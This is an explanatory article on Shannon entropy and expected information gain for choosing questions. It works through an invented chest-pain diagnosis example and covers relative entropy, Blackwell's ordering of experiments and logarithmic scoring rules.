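# Shannon entropy and expected information gain in choosing what to ask

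## What does Shannon entropy measure?

Shannon entropy measures, in a single number, how uncertain someone is about which of a set of possible answers is true, given the probability they assign to each. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper about how much information a telegraph or telephone line can carry. Statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have since used it to choose what to ask. By this measure, a good question is one whose answer should reduce the questioner's entropy a lot. The average reduction expected from a question is called its expected information gain.

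The word "entropy" comes from physics, where Rudolf Clausius coined it in 1865 for a quantity that relates heat to temperature. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (Landsman, 2026) retells the story that the mathematician John von Neumann recommended the name to Shannon, partly because physicists already had a function of the same form, and partly because most people don't know what entropy really is, so anyone who brings it up will win the argument.

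### Hypotheses and their probabilities

In an invented example, a patient comes to a doctor with chest pain. The doctor considers four possible causes: acid reflux, with a probability of 0.50; a strained muscle, 0.30; acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks, 0.15; and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, 0.05. Each possible cause is a hypothesis. The example assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, so the probabilities add up to 1.

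The doctor's probabilities before hearing an answer are called the prior. They are degrees of belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes as measures of how confident a particular person is that a hypothesis is true. A colleague who has already looked at the patient's heart tracing may have a different prior without either of them having made a mistake.

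Now the doctor presses on the patient's chest and asks whether that brings on the pain. Suppose that 70% of patients with a strained muscle would answer yes, but only 10% of those with reflux and 20% of those with either of the other two conditions. These percentages are likelihoods, meaning probabilities of an answer if a given hypothesis is true. A likelihood is easy to confuse with the probability of the hypothesis given the answer, but the two can differ greatly. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses figures showing that 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, while only about 8% of Americans of that age died that year.

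Bayes' rule leads from the one to the other:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ probability of the answer

The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after the answer. To find the probability of a yes, the doctor multiplies each prior by its likelihood and adds the products. These are 0.05 for reflux, 0.21 for muscle strain, 0.03 for acute coronary syndrome and 0.01 for pulmonary embolism, for a total of 0.30. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the posteriors. Muscle strain rises from 0.30 to 0.70, while reflux falls from 0.50 to about 0.17, acute coronary syndrome from 0.15 to 0.10, and pulmonary embolism from 0.05 to about 0.03.

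### Surprise

When the doctor eventually learns the true cause, a pulmonary embolism would be much more surprising than reflux. Surprisal measures how surprising an event is. An event with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p, which is the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give 1/p. The unit is the bit, short for "binary digit", a word that Shannon credits to the statistician J. W. Tukey. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of one bit. In an example from Baez (2024), three fair coins land heads, tails, heads. That exact outcome has a probability of 1/8, so anyone who learns of it receives three bits.

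Taking a logarithm makes the surprises of independent events add. Landsman starts from a simpler candidate, 1/p, which also grows as an event becomes less likely but lacks this property. Suppose a coin lands heads and a die shows a six. Under 1/p, the surprises are 2 and 6, so the joint surprise should be 8. But the probability of both events is 1/12, which gives a joint surprise of 12.

The surprises of two independent events should add. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) treats the surprise of seeing both events as the surprise of seeing one plus whatever surprise remains in the other. If the events are a coin flip and an independent die roll, seeing the coin land leaves the die roll as surprising as it was before. So the surprise of an event with probability p × q must equal the surprise for p plus the surprise for q.

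These requirements almost completely determine the formula. Suppose an event of probability 1/2 carries one bit. Two independent events of that kind have a joint probability of 1/4, so an event of probability 1/4 must carry two bits. By the same reasoning, an event of probability 1/8 must carry three bits, and one of probability 0.707 must carry half a bit, because two such independent events have a joint probability of about 1/2. We can find as many values as we like this way, and they fix the values in between because a likelier event can never be more surprising. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) states that the only non-negative functions that meet these requirements have the form −log p. Changing the base of the logarithm changes only the unit.

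Two unrelated patients with the same chest-pain prior illustrate the rule. If one turns out to have a pulmonary embolism and the other reflux, the surprisals are 4.32 bits and 1 bit, which add up to 5.32 bits. The joint probability is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, and −log₂ 0.025 is also 5.32.

### Average surprise

Before the truth comes out, the doctor cannot know which of the four surprises is on its way, but can work out how large it will be on average. That average is the entropy, usually written H:

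H = −Σ p log₂ p

The symbol Σ means to add up the terms for all the hypotheses. Each term is a hypothesis's surprisal multiplied by its probability.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Muscle strain | 0.30 | 1.737 | 0.521 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.15 | 2.737 | 0.411 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 4.322 | 0.216 |
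| Entropy | | | 1.648 |

Pulmonary embolism has by far the largest surprisal but adds the least to the total, because the doctor expects only one in twenty such patients to have it.

Benish does the same calculation for a patient with four possible diseases, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and gets 1.75 bits. In this case, that is also the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the disease. Both patients have a leading diagnosis with probability 1/2, but Benish's patient is a slightly more uncertain case because the remaining probability is spread more evenly across the other diseases.

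Entropy is lowest, at 0 bits, when one hypothesis is certain. If the doctor is certain of reflux, its surprisal is zero and the other hypotheses add nothing to the sum. Shannon notes that entropy is zero only in this case. Entropy is highest when all the hypotheses are equally likely. A doctor who has no reason to favour any of the four causes gives each a probability of 0.25, so every surprisal is 2 bits and the average is also 2 bits. For n hypotheses the maximum is log₂ n, which is about 1.58 bits for three, 2 for four and 2.32 for five. With 1.648 bits, the doctor is a little more uncertain than someone facing three equally likely diagnoses.

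### Why this formula and no other

Averaging the surprisals is one way to arrive at entropy. Shannon took a different route. He wrote down what any reasonable measure of uncertainty should satisfy, and then showed that only one formula does. Shannon had three requirements:

1. Continuity: a very small change in the probabilities makes only a very small change in the uncertainty.
2. Growth: when all the options are equally likely, more options mean more uncertainty.
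3. Grouping: if someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the total uncertainty stays the same. It equals the uncertainty of the opening choice plus the average uncertainty of the choices that may follow, each counted in proportion to the chance of having to make it.

Continuity and growth need little defence. Grouping is easier to see in an example. Instead of asking straight away which of the four diseases the patient has, the doctor could begin by asking whether the cause is harmless (reflux or muscle strain, 0.80 together) or dangerous (acute coronary syndrome or pulmonary embolism, 0.20 together). The entropy of that split is 0.722 bits. If the cause is harmless, the probabilities of reflux and strain become 0.625 and 0.375, with an entropy of 0.954 bits. If it is dangerous, acute coronary syndrome has a probability of 0.75 and pulmonary embolism 0.25, with an entropy of 0.811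 bits. Then

0.722 + 0.80 × 0.954 + 0.20 × 0.811 = 1.648 bits,

the same as before.

Shannon proved that the only measures meeting all three requirements have the form −K Σ p log p, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. The short proof begins with equally likely options. Choosing one of eight is equivalent to making three successive choices between two, so by the grouping requirement it has three times the uncertainty of a single choice between two. One bit is the uncertainty of that single choice.

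Three is not a power of two, but a series of choices among three options can be compared with powers of two. Five such choices have 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, which is between 2⁷ = 128 and 2⁸ = 256. By the growth requirement, the five choices must therefore carry between 7 and 8 bits in total, or between 1.4 and 1.6 bits each. Longer series narrow this range as closely as desired around log₂ 3, about 1.585. The same argument works for any number of options, so a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits.

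Unequal probabilities follow from a trick with tickets. Picture the chest-pain prior as a box of twenty tickets: ten with reflux written on them, six with muscle strain, three with acute coronary syndrome and one with pulmonary embolism. Drawing one ticket at random carries log₂ 20 = 4.322 bits. By grouping, this total is the uncertainty about the disease plus the average uncertainty about which of that disease's tickets came out. The latter is

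0.50 × log₂ 10 + 0.30 × log₂ 6 + 0.15 × log₂ 3 + 0.05 × log₂ 1 = 2.674 bits.

That leaves 1.648 bits for the disease. Such a box can represent any probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers, and continuity extends the argument to irrational probabilities.

Entropy's uniqueness depends mostly on the grouping rule. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) contains a proof that continuity and a general form of this rule determine entropy up to a constant factor, without a separate growth requirement. The claim that entropy is the one right measure of uncertainty is therefore only about as strong as the case for grouping. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, otherwise a great advocate of entropy, found the rule less intuitively compelling than the other requirements and invited readers to look for an alternative. Lad, Sanfilippo and Agrò (2011) responded in *Extropy* with a measure, also called extropy, that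 replaces each p in the formula with 1 − p and satisfies continuity and growth but not grouping. The chest-pain prior has an extropy of 1.130 bits, but a doctor who split harmless from dangerous causes and then added up the extropies by Shannon's rule would get 1.648 bits, because extropy equals entropy when there are only two options.

Shannon called the theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory" and expected the real justification to come from what one could do with the definition, a view that Landsman shares. A more practical argument for grouping, for someone who asks questions, is that questions come one after another. With entropy, the uncertainty an answer is expected to remove and the uncertainty expected to remain add up to the initial uncertainty.

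### Only the probabilities count

The formula for entropy contains only probabilities. The patient's disease is already fixed, so the 1.648 bits describe the doctor's state of knowledge. Baez illustrates this with two puzzles about a trick coin that always lands heads. Hearing the result of five flips gives five bits of information to someone who believes the coin is fair, but none to someone who knows about the trick.

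Entropy also doesn't depend on which hypothesis has which probability. Suppose the doctor had given pulmonary embolism the 0.50 and reflux the 0.05. Most people would find that patient much more worrying, but the entropy would still be 1.648 bits, because the table above would hold the same four numbers in a different order. Shannon left meaning out deliberately. Messages usually mean something, he wrote, but their meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting them, since the equipment has to handle any message that someone might send.

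Benish compares a report that a patient with a 50-50 chance of survival has died with a report that a tossed coin has come up heads. Each report carries exactly one bit of information, even though the death matters far more.

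## How is the expected information gain of a question calculated?

A doctor choosing a question doesn't yet know what the patient will say, so the question's score has to be an average over the possible answers. The expected information gain is the doctor's entropy now minus the entropy the doctor expects to have after hearing the answer:

expected information gain = H(hypotheses) − Σ P(answer) × H(hypotheses after that answer)

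The sum runs over all possible answers, each weighted by its probability. According to *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015), the statistician Dennis Lindley was the first to measure the information from an experiment in this Bayesian way, in 1956.

### A noisy question

Suppose the doctor asks the patient with chest pain whether the pain gets worse after meals. In this invented example, a patient with reflux says yes with probability 0.8, and a patient with any of the other three conditions says yes with probability 0.2. The probability of a yes is therefore 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.50. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors:

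| Hypothesis | Prior | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Muscle strain | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.648 | 0.981 | 1.758 |

A yes lowers the entropy by 0.667 bits, while a no raises it by 0.111 bits because it makes the leading diagnosis less likely and spreads the probability more evenly over the four diagnoses. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected entropy after the answer is 1.370 bits. The expected information gain is 1.648 − 1.370 = 0.278 bits.

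The doctor could instead press on the chest and ask whether that brings on the pain. With the likelihoods given earlier, a yes (probability 0.30) would leave 1.287 bits of entropy and a no (0.70) would leave 1.462. Either answer would make the doctor more certain, but the average is 1.410 bits, for an expected gain of only 0.238. The question about meals has a higher expected gain, even though a no would make the doctor less certain, because a yes would reduce the entropy so much.

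Unlike entropy, the expected information gain depends on which disease has which probability. If pulmonary embolism had a probability of 0.50 and reflux 0.05, the expected gain from the question about meals would be only 0.056 bits, because the question separates reflux from everything else and the doctor would already think reflux unlikely.

### Starting from the answer

There is a quicker way to reach 0.278, which needs no posteriors. Before asking, the doctor is uncertain about both the disease and the answer. By Shannon's grouping rule, the total uncertainty is the same whichever of the two the doctor learns first:

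H(disease) + average H(answer, given the disease) = H(answer) + average H(disease, given the answer)

For the question about meals, this is 1.648 + 0.722 = 1.000 + 1.370. Moving one term to each side gives

expected information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the disease).

The answer has an entropy of 1 bit, since yes and no are equally likely. If the disease were known, the answer would still have an entropy of 0.722 bits, because for every disease one answer has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2. The expected information gain is the difference, 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, as before.

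The subtracted term measures the noise in the answer. If all patients with reflux said yes and all the others said no, there would be no noise and the question's expected gain would be a full bit. Answers that are right 80% of the time therefore carry little more than a quarter as much information as answers that are always right. Because the noise can't be less than zero, no yes/no question can have an expected gain of more than one bit.

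*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of methods for choosing experiments, derives the same equality for continuous quantities, with integrals in place of sums. It uses "expected information gain" interchangeably with "mutual information", the usual name in communication theory. The information is mutual because, on average, learning the answer tells the doctor as much about the disease as learning the disease would tell the doctor about the answer.

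Answers can also have more than two values, and reducing them to yes or no can lose information. Benish considers a hypothetical test for a disease with a prior probability of 0.2, where the readings of healthy and sick people follow bell curves with centres one standard deviation apart. The exact reading has an expected gain of 0.106 bits. Reporting only "normal" or "abnormal", even with the best cutoff, reduces the expected gain by about a third, to 0.071 bits.

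### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

A question whose answer is hard to predict can still have an expected information gain of zero. Suppose the doctor asks the patient to toss a fair coin. The result has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a yes/no answer can have. Its entropy would still be 1 bit for someone who knew the disease, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

A less obvious case comes from Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, which presents a method that uses expected information gain to choose a language model's questions. In their example, a player of twenty questions is trying to identify a famous person, already knows that he is male and was born in the 20th century, and is still considering Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley, among others. The illustrative values, in bits, are:

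| Possible next question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy, given the person | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was this person born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The player can't predict the answer to the question about music, and still couldn't after learning that the person was Barack Obama. Hearing "thrash metal" therefore does almost nothing to help the player tell Obama from Presley. Someone who looked only at the entropy of the answer would rate this question nearly as highly as the one about Europe. The player learns nothing from the question about Antarctica because the answer is already predictable, since it is no for every candidate.

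Choudhury and colleagues note that several earlier methods for language models assumed that the hypothesis fully determines the answer, which leaves out the noise term. This omission doesn't affect which question is chosen when every question is equally noisy. *Optimal experimental design* gives the example of measurements whose random error has the same distribution in every experiment. The noise term is then constant, so the experiment with the least predictable result is also the most informative. Questions put to people are rarely equally noisy, because some are vague, some ask about things people don't remember, and some have little to do with what the questioner wants to know.

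### How far an answer moves the probabilities

A further way to calculate the gain starts with a single answer. Hearing it can change the surprisal of every hypothesis. Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average fall in surprisal, using the posterior probabilities as weights:

relative entropy = Σ posterior × log₂ (posterior ÷ prior)

If the patient says the pain gets worse after meals, the probability of reflux rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and its surprisal falls by 0.678 bits. The other three probabilities shrink to 0.4 times their old values, so their surprisals each rise by 1.322 bits. The relative entropy is 0.80 × 0.678 − 0.20 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits. If the patient says no, the probability of reflux shrinks to 0.4 times its old value and the others grow by a factor of 1.6, so the relative entropy is again 0.278 bits.

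The expected information gain is therefore 0.278 bits, the average over the two answers. The averages always agree, although the values for individual answers usually differ. When the doctor presses on the chest, a yes has a relative entropy of 0.514 bits and a no has 0.120 bits. The weighted average is 0.30 × 0.514 + 0.70 × 0.120 = 0.238 bits, the same gain as before.

The relative entropy of an answer is the average of the old surprisals, weighted by the new probabilities, minus the new entropy. The fall in entropy is the same except that the old surprisals are weighted by the old probabilities. In the question about meals, a yes shifts weight towards reflux, the least surprising diagnosis, and lowers the average of the old surprisals from 1.648 to 1.259 bits. A no shifts weight away from reflux and raises it to 2.036. The posteriors, weighted by the probability of each answer, average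 to the prior, so 1.259 and 2.036, weighted the same way, average to 1.648. The two measures therefore have the same average over all the answers.

### Why the expected gain is never negative

Relative entropy is never negative, a fact that Krause, in *Information Theory and Medical Decision*, gives under its usual name, Gibbs' inequality. The proof is short. For any positive number x, the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1. Put prior ÷ posterior in place of x and multiply both sides by the posterior:

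posterior × ln (prior ÷ posterior) ≤ prior − posterior

When this inequality is summed over the hypotheses that the answer leaves possible, the right-hand side is at most zero, because their posteriors sum to 1 and their priors to at most 1. The left-hand side is the negative of the relative entropy, apart from the change of units, so the relative entropy is at least zero. It is zero only if the answer leaves every probability unchanged.

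The expected information gain is an average of relative entropies, so it can't be negative either. It is zero only if no answer would change any probability. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) note in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* that this means the answer is independent of the hypothesis. Asking the patient to toss a coin, for example, has zero expected information gain.

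This guarantee applies to the average over answers, not to each answer. In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis (2021) recalls replying to a colleague on Twitter that information gain could never be negative, which contradicted a table in one of Gureckis's own papers. Communication theorists mostly use "information gain" for the average, while psychologists often use it for the fall in entropy after one particular answer, which can be negative. Lindley noted in 1956 that a surprising result may leave us less sure than we were before the experiment. He also proved that "any experiment is informative, on the average", as long as the results depend on what we are trying to learn.

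That average uses the questioner's own probabilities. Suppose the doctor expects half of patients like this one to say that the pain gets worse after meals, but only one in ten actually would. The doctor's entropy would then fall by 0.667 bits a tenth of the time and rise by 0.111 bits the rest of the time, an average rise of 0.033 bits. Gureckis describes simulations by Fred Callaway in which a badly mistaken prior makes information gain negative even when averaged over many samples of data. The guarantee also requires the questioner's beliefs to be coherent, so that the possible posteriors average back to the prior. Bayes' rule ensures this, but it may not hold if someone estimates the probabilities separately before and after an answer.

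### How much did one answer tell the doctor?

If the patient says no to the question about meals, the doctor gains −0.111 bits of information as measured by the fall in entropy, or 0.278 bits as measured by relative entropy. We can't use the expected gain to choose between these measures, because both have the same average over the possible answers.

Medical researchers have argued for decades over whether to measure information by the fall in entropy. Asch, Patton and Hershey (1990) raised an early objection in *Knowing for the Sake of Knowing*, an article on why patients may value a test result that won't change their treatment. Guo, Lincoln and colleagues, in *Exploring A New Best Information Algorithm for Iliad*, illustrate the problem with a finding that raises the probability of a disease from 0.1 to 0.9. The entropy is 0.469 bits before and after, so by this measure the finding brought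 no information, although the doctor now thinks the disease very likely instead of unlikely. Asch and colleagues proposed measuring how far a test can be expected to move the probability of disease from its prior value.

Guo and colleagues, working on a diagnostic program called Iliad, tried a repair suggested by earlier researchers. A probability moving from 0.1 to 0.9 passes through 0.5, where entropy peaks at 1 bit. They added the rise in entropy before the peak to the fall after it, which gives 1.062 bits. Six specialists in internal medicine compared the resulting advice with that of four other scoring rules at 18 points in three lung cases. The repaired measure did better than Iliad's existing rule, but no better than using the change in probability. The repair is also hard to extend to several diseases, because there are many possible routes between two sets of four probabilities,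 and only some of them pass through the peak.

Benish proposed relative entropy for the purpose in 1999. For the change from 0.1 to 0.9, it gives 2.536 bits. In the earlier example with four diseases, Benish imagines a test result that leaves the same four probabilities but assigns three of them to different diseases:

| Disease | Before | After | Fall in surprisal (bits) | After × fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
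| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | −1 | −0.125 |
| Total | | | | 0.625 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits before and after this result, but the leading diagnosis has changed from disease 2 to disease 3, and the relative entropy is 0.625 bits. This result is the least likely of the test's three. The other two have relative entropies of 0.227 and 0.343 bits, and the probability-weighted average of all three is 0.345 bits. A doctor calculating the expected gain before ordering the test would get the same answer using either the reduction in entropy or the relative entropy.

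The two measures can also disagree when a result does more than reorder the probabilities. In a hypothetical arthritis case from Krause, osteoarthritis has a probability of 0.5, gout 0.25, and pseudogout and all other causes 0.125 each. A positive result on one test reduces osteoarthritis to 0.1 and raises gout and pseudogout to 0.4 each. The entropy falls by only 0.03 bits, but the relative entropy is 0.68 bits. A positive result on another test rules out everything but gout and pseudogout and leaves them equally likely, giving a relative entropy of 1.5 bits. Krause treats this comparison as a way to choose between the tests, but it covers only positive results. To choose in advance, a doctor would also need to consider the negative results and the probability of each result.

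Relative entropy also has weaknesses. It is positive whether the doctor ends up more or less certain, so, as Ebrahimi and colleagues note, it shows that the probabilities have changed but not which set is more informative. It also doesn't add up over successive answers. In an example from Benish, a screening test raises a person's probability of cancer from 0.05 to 0.30, and a more definitive test then lowers it to 0.01. The relative entropies of the two steps are 0.467 and 0.446 bits, but the relative entropy from start to finish is only 0.036 bits. Entropy, by contrast, goes from 0.286 to 0.881 to 0.081 bits, and the two changes add up to the overall change.

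Benish can make the information add up by using the final probabilities as the weights for both steps. The screening test then provided −0.410 bits and the later test 0.446, for a total of 0.036. With this method, however, a single result can again carry negative information, and nobody can calculate the value of the screening result until the later test is done. Benish adds that the screening result was correct despite its negative value. It placed the person in a group in which 30% have cancer, and this person turned out to be very unlikely to have it.

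Blachman (1968) showed in *The amount of information that y gives about X* that no single measure of what one result tells us has all the desirable properties of the average, so some compromise is unavoidable. The formula depends on whether we require the measure to be additive or never negative. Blachman called the never-negative formula the more useful and accepted of the two.

The fall in entropy is still used to measure the information gained from a single finding. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, defines information gain as the entropy before a finding minus the entropy after it, although the article cites Benish. In its main example, a family doctor considers four diagnoses equally likely, then a finding raises the probability of one to 0.70 and lowers the others to 0.10 each. The entropy falls from 2.0 to 1.36 bits, a gain of 0.64. The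 relative entropy is also 0.64 bits, because all four diagnoses were equally surprising beforehand, so shifting probability among them doesn't change the average of those initial surprise values.

The two measures stop agreeing once one diagnosis is more likely than the others. Willis also writes that a test that moves a diagnosis from 10% to 70% carries far more information than one that moves it from 10% to 13%. If the doctor is only trying to tell whether the patient has that disease, both results raise the entropy, the larger move by 0.41 bits and the smaller by 0.09. By the article's definition, the result Willis considers more informative therefore has the lower information gain. Relative entropy ranks the results as Willis does, with 1.49 bits for the larger move and 0.007 for the smaller. Relative entropy is the better measure for a doctor who wants to know how much a result should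 change their mind, while the change in entropy is more useful for one who wants to know whether the diagnosis is more settled.

### Asking a second question

Expected gains add up as long as the doctor recalculates the gain of each new question from the current probabilities. Pressing on the chest had an expected gain of 0.238 bits at the start. This falls to 0.141 bits if the patient has said that the pain gets worse after meals, because reflux is now so likely, and to 0.234 bits if the patient has said no. Both figures assume that, for a given disease, the answer about meals has no bearing on the answer about pressing. The average is 0.188 bits, so the two questions together have an expected gain of 0.278 + 0.188 = 0.466 bits, less than the 0.516 bits from adding their separate gains at the start.

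Overlap of this kind also appears in real data. Benish analyses a study of 1,057 patients, 190 of whom had a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. The expected information gain is 0.111 bits for a score based on the patient's history and physical examination, and 0.125 bits for a blood test for a protein called d-dimer. The expected gain from both together is 0.197 bits, so for a doctor who already has the score, the blood test adds an expected 0.086 bits.

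Two tests can also have a higher expected gain together than the sum of their separate gains. In a hypothetical example from Benish, one test has an expected gain of 0.281 bits and another 0.083 bits, but the two together have an expected gain of 0.424 bits. The total is higher because the two readings tend to rise and fall together in healthy people, while in sick people one tends to rise as the other falls, and a doctor can't see that pattern from one reading alone.

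## Why choose experiments by the information they give?

A doctor who asks the question with the highest expected information gain takes for granted that reducing entropy is the right aim. Bayesian experimental design starts a step earlier, with what the answer is for. The experimenter needs a prior over the hypotheses, a likelihood for every possible result of each available experiment, and a utility, which is a number for how good each decision would be if a given hypothesis were true. A question to a patient counts as an experiment, and so does a blood test or a clinical trial. For each experiment, the experimenter then:

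1. uses Bayes' rule to find the posterior after each possible result;
2. finds the decision with the highest expected utility under each posterior;
3. averages those utilities, weighting each by the probability of the result, and subtracts the cost of the experiment.

The best experiment is the one with the highest total.

The utility is often the hardest part to supply. A doctor would have to say how many needless scans are as bad as one missed pulmonary embolism, and a physicist measuring a constant may have no decision in mind. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, dealt with experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Lindley proposed choosing these experiments to maximise expected information gain instead of expected utility.

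### Experiments that are better for everyone

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) had used a more cautious definition, from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. It counts one experiment as more informative than another only if it serves at least as well in every decision problem. The comparison doesn't require choosing a utility or a prior, because it covers all of them.

Suppose the patient with chest pain speaks through an interpreter who reverses one in ten answers about meals, whatever the disease. A doctor who heard the patient directly could imitate the interpreter by reversing one answer in ten at random, so the direct answer is at least as good for any decision the doctor has to make. The interpreter's version is a garbling of the direct answer, and its expected information gain is 0.173 bits, compared with 0.278 bits for the direct answer.

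Blackwell proved that an experiment is at least as good as any garbling of it. The converse is that if one experiment is at least as good as a second for every decision, the second is equivalent to a garbling of the first. In 1951, Blackwell proved the converse only for two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein then extended it to experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

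Garbling makes an answer less useful because it averages the posteriors. After hearing the patient directly, the doctor gives reflux a probability of 0.80 or 0.20. Through the interpreter these become 0.74 and 0.26, because each reported answer is a mixture of true and reversed ones. A doctor who knows only the average of two sets of probabilities has to choose one decision for both, instead of one suited to each. The best expected utility a doctor can reach is therefore a convex function of the probabilities, which means its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. Börgers proves in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (2023) that one experiment is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense exactly when it gives every continuous convex function of the posterior at least as high an average. Negative entropy is one of these functions, so the more informative experiment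 never has the lower expected information gain.

This holds only on average. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* gives an example in which a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 if one hypothesis is true, and anywhere between 1 and 4 if the other is. Two times out of three, the reading falls between 1 and 3 and gives no information about which hypothesis is true. Otherwise it identifies the true one. Someone who hears only whether the reading was above 2 always learns something, but with equal priors the expected gain is only 0.082 bits, compared with 0.333 bits for the full reading.

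Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of experiments unranked, including the doctor's two questions, because neither is better for everybody. Suppose a doctor only wants to name the right disease. Naming reflux straight away gives a 0.50 probability of being right. Asking about meals first raises this to 0.64, and pressing on the chest raises it to 0.66. This doctor should press on the chest, although the question about meals has the higher expected information gain, 0.278 bits against 0.238.

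Blackwell's ordering also leaves some pairs of experiments unranked in ordinary statistics. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) cites a theorem about experiments that estimate the coefficients of a linear equation from measurements with normally distributed errors of known size. One such experiment ranks above another only if it estimates every weighted combination of the coefficients at least as precisely. If one drug trial is better for measuring the effect of the dose and another is better for measuring how patients do without the drug, the ordering ranks neither above the other.

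### Getting paid for honest probabilities

Lindley's measure ranks every pair of experiments once the prior is given, using one convex function, negative entropy, from the infinitely many that Blackwell considers. Bernardo (1979) gave a reason for this choice in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. He accepted that a scientist can't normally be expected to have "a clear idea of the utility of his results", but treated reporting those results as itself a decision.

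In the chest-pain example, the doctor reports a probability for each of the four diseases and receives a score once the true disease is known. A formula for such a score is called a scoring rule. Bernardo's result requires the rule to be smooth and to meet two other conditions.

The first is that the rule must be strictly proper, which means that a doctor gets the highest expected score only by reporting what he or she believes. Some natural rules fail this test. If the score were the probability reported for the true disease, the doctor would expect 0.365 from an honest report and 0.50 from pretending to be certain of reflux.

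The second condition is locality. The score may depend on which disease the patient has and on the probability the doctor gave it, but not on how the doctor divided the remaining probability among the other diseases.

Only a logarithm meets both conditions. sahel13, in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a blog post that shares Bernardo's title, sets out the result for continuous quantities. With a list of diseases, the argument goes like this:

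1. Suppose the doctor moves a sliver of reported probability from muscle strain to reflux. The expected score rises by the doctor's true probability of reflux times the slope of the score for reflux. It falls by the same product for muscle strain.
2. If honesty is the best policy, an honest doctor has nothing to gain from a small move in either direction. The product of probability and slope must therefore be the same for every disease.
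3. Now hold reflux at 0.50 and divide the other 0.50 differently among the other three. The product for reflux stays the same, so the products for the others must too, even though their probabilities have changed. Repeating this with other probabilities shows that the product is always the same constant, A.
4. The slope at a reported probability q is therefore A ÷ q, and the only functions with this slope are A log q + B. The number B may differ from disease to disease.

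The argument needs at least three hypotheses. With two, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so locality rules nothing out.

In the simplest case, the score is log₂ q. An honest doctor with the chest-pain prior expects a score of Σ p log₂ p = −1.648, the negative of the entropy. A doctor with the same beliefs who reported 0.25 for every disease would expect −2. The difference is the relative entropy between the beliefs and the report. Relative entropy is positive whenever the two differ, which confirms that the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

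After asking about meals, the doctor expects a score of −0.981 if the patient says yes and −1.758 if the patient says no. These average −1.370, up from −1.648 before asking. The increase of 0.278 equals the question's expected information gain. The constants A and B don't affect the choice of question. A only changes the unit, and B has the same expected value before and after asking because the posteriors average to the prior.

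The result is exact, but it depends heavily on locality, which sahel13 calls reasonable but admits is harder to motivate than honesty. Locality has some appeal because it seems odd to reward a forecaster for how they divided probability among things that didn't happen. In medicine, though, that division can matter. Suppose two doctors each gave a probability of 0.05 to pulmonary embolism, which the patient turns out to have. A local rule gives them the same score, even if one gave acute coronary syndrome 0.90 and would have sent the patient to hospital, while the other gave reflux 0.90 and would have sent the patient home.

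Without locality, many proper scoring rules remain, and they can disagree about which experiment is best. Pruss (2025) finds that for one experiment to be at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule, it must have at least as high an average for every convex function of the posterior, which is again Blackwell's condition. So requiring only that a scoring rule reward honest reports of probabilities doesn't rank any more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's condition does. Adding locality singles out the logarithmic rule, which does rank more pairs.

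### Each decision has its own uncertainty

DeGroot turned the argument around by starting from an arbitrary decision problem. For any set of probabilities, there is a highest expected utility that the decision maker can reach. Its shortfall from the utility they could expect if they knew the truth is a measure of their uncertainty, and the information in an experiment is the amount by which it should reduce that uncertainty. Three of the cases DeGroot works through are:

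| Task | Best decision | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Report probabilities for a logarithmic score | The probabilities one believes | Entropy |
| Estimate a number, with a penalty equal to the squared error | The mean | Variance |
| Name the true hypothesis, with a reward only if right | The most probable hypothesis | 1 minus the highest probability |

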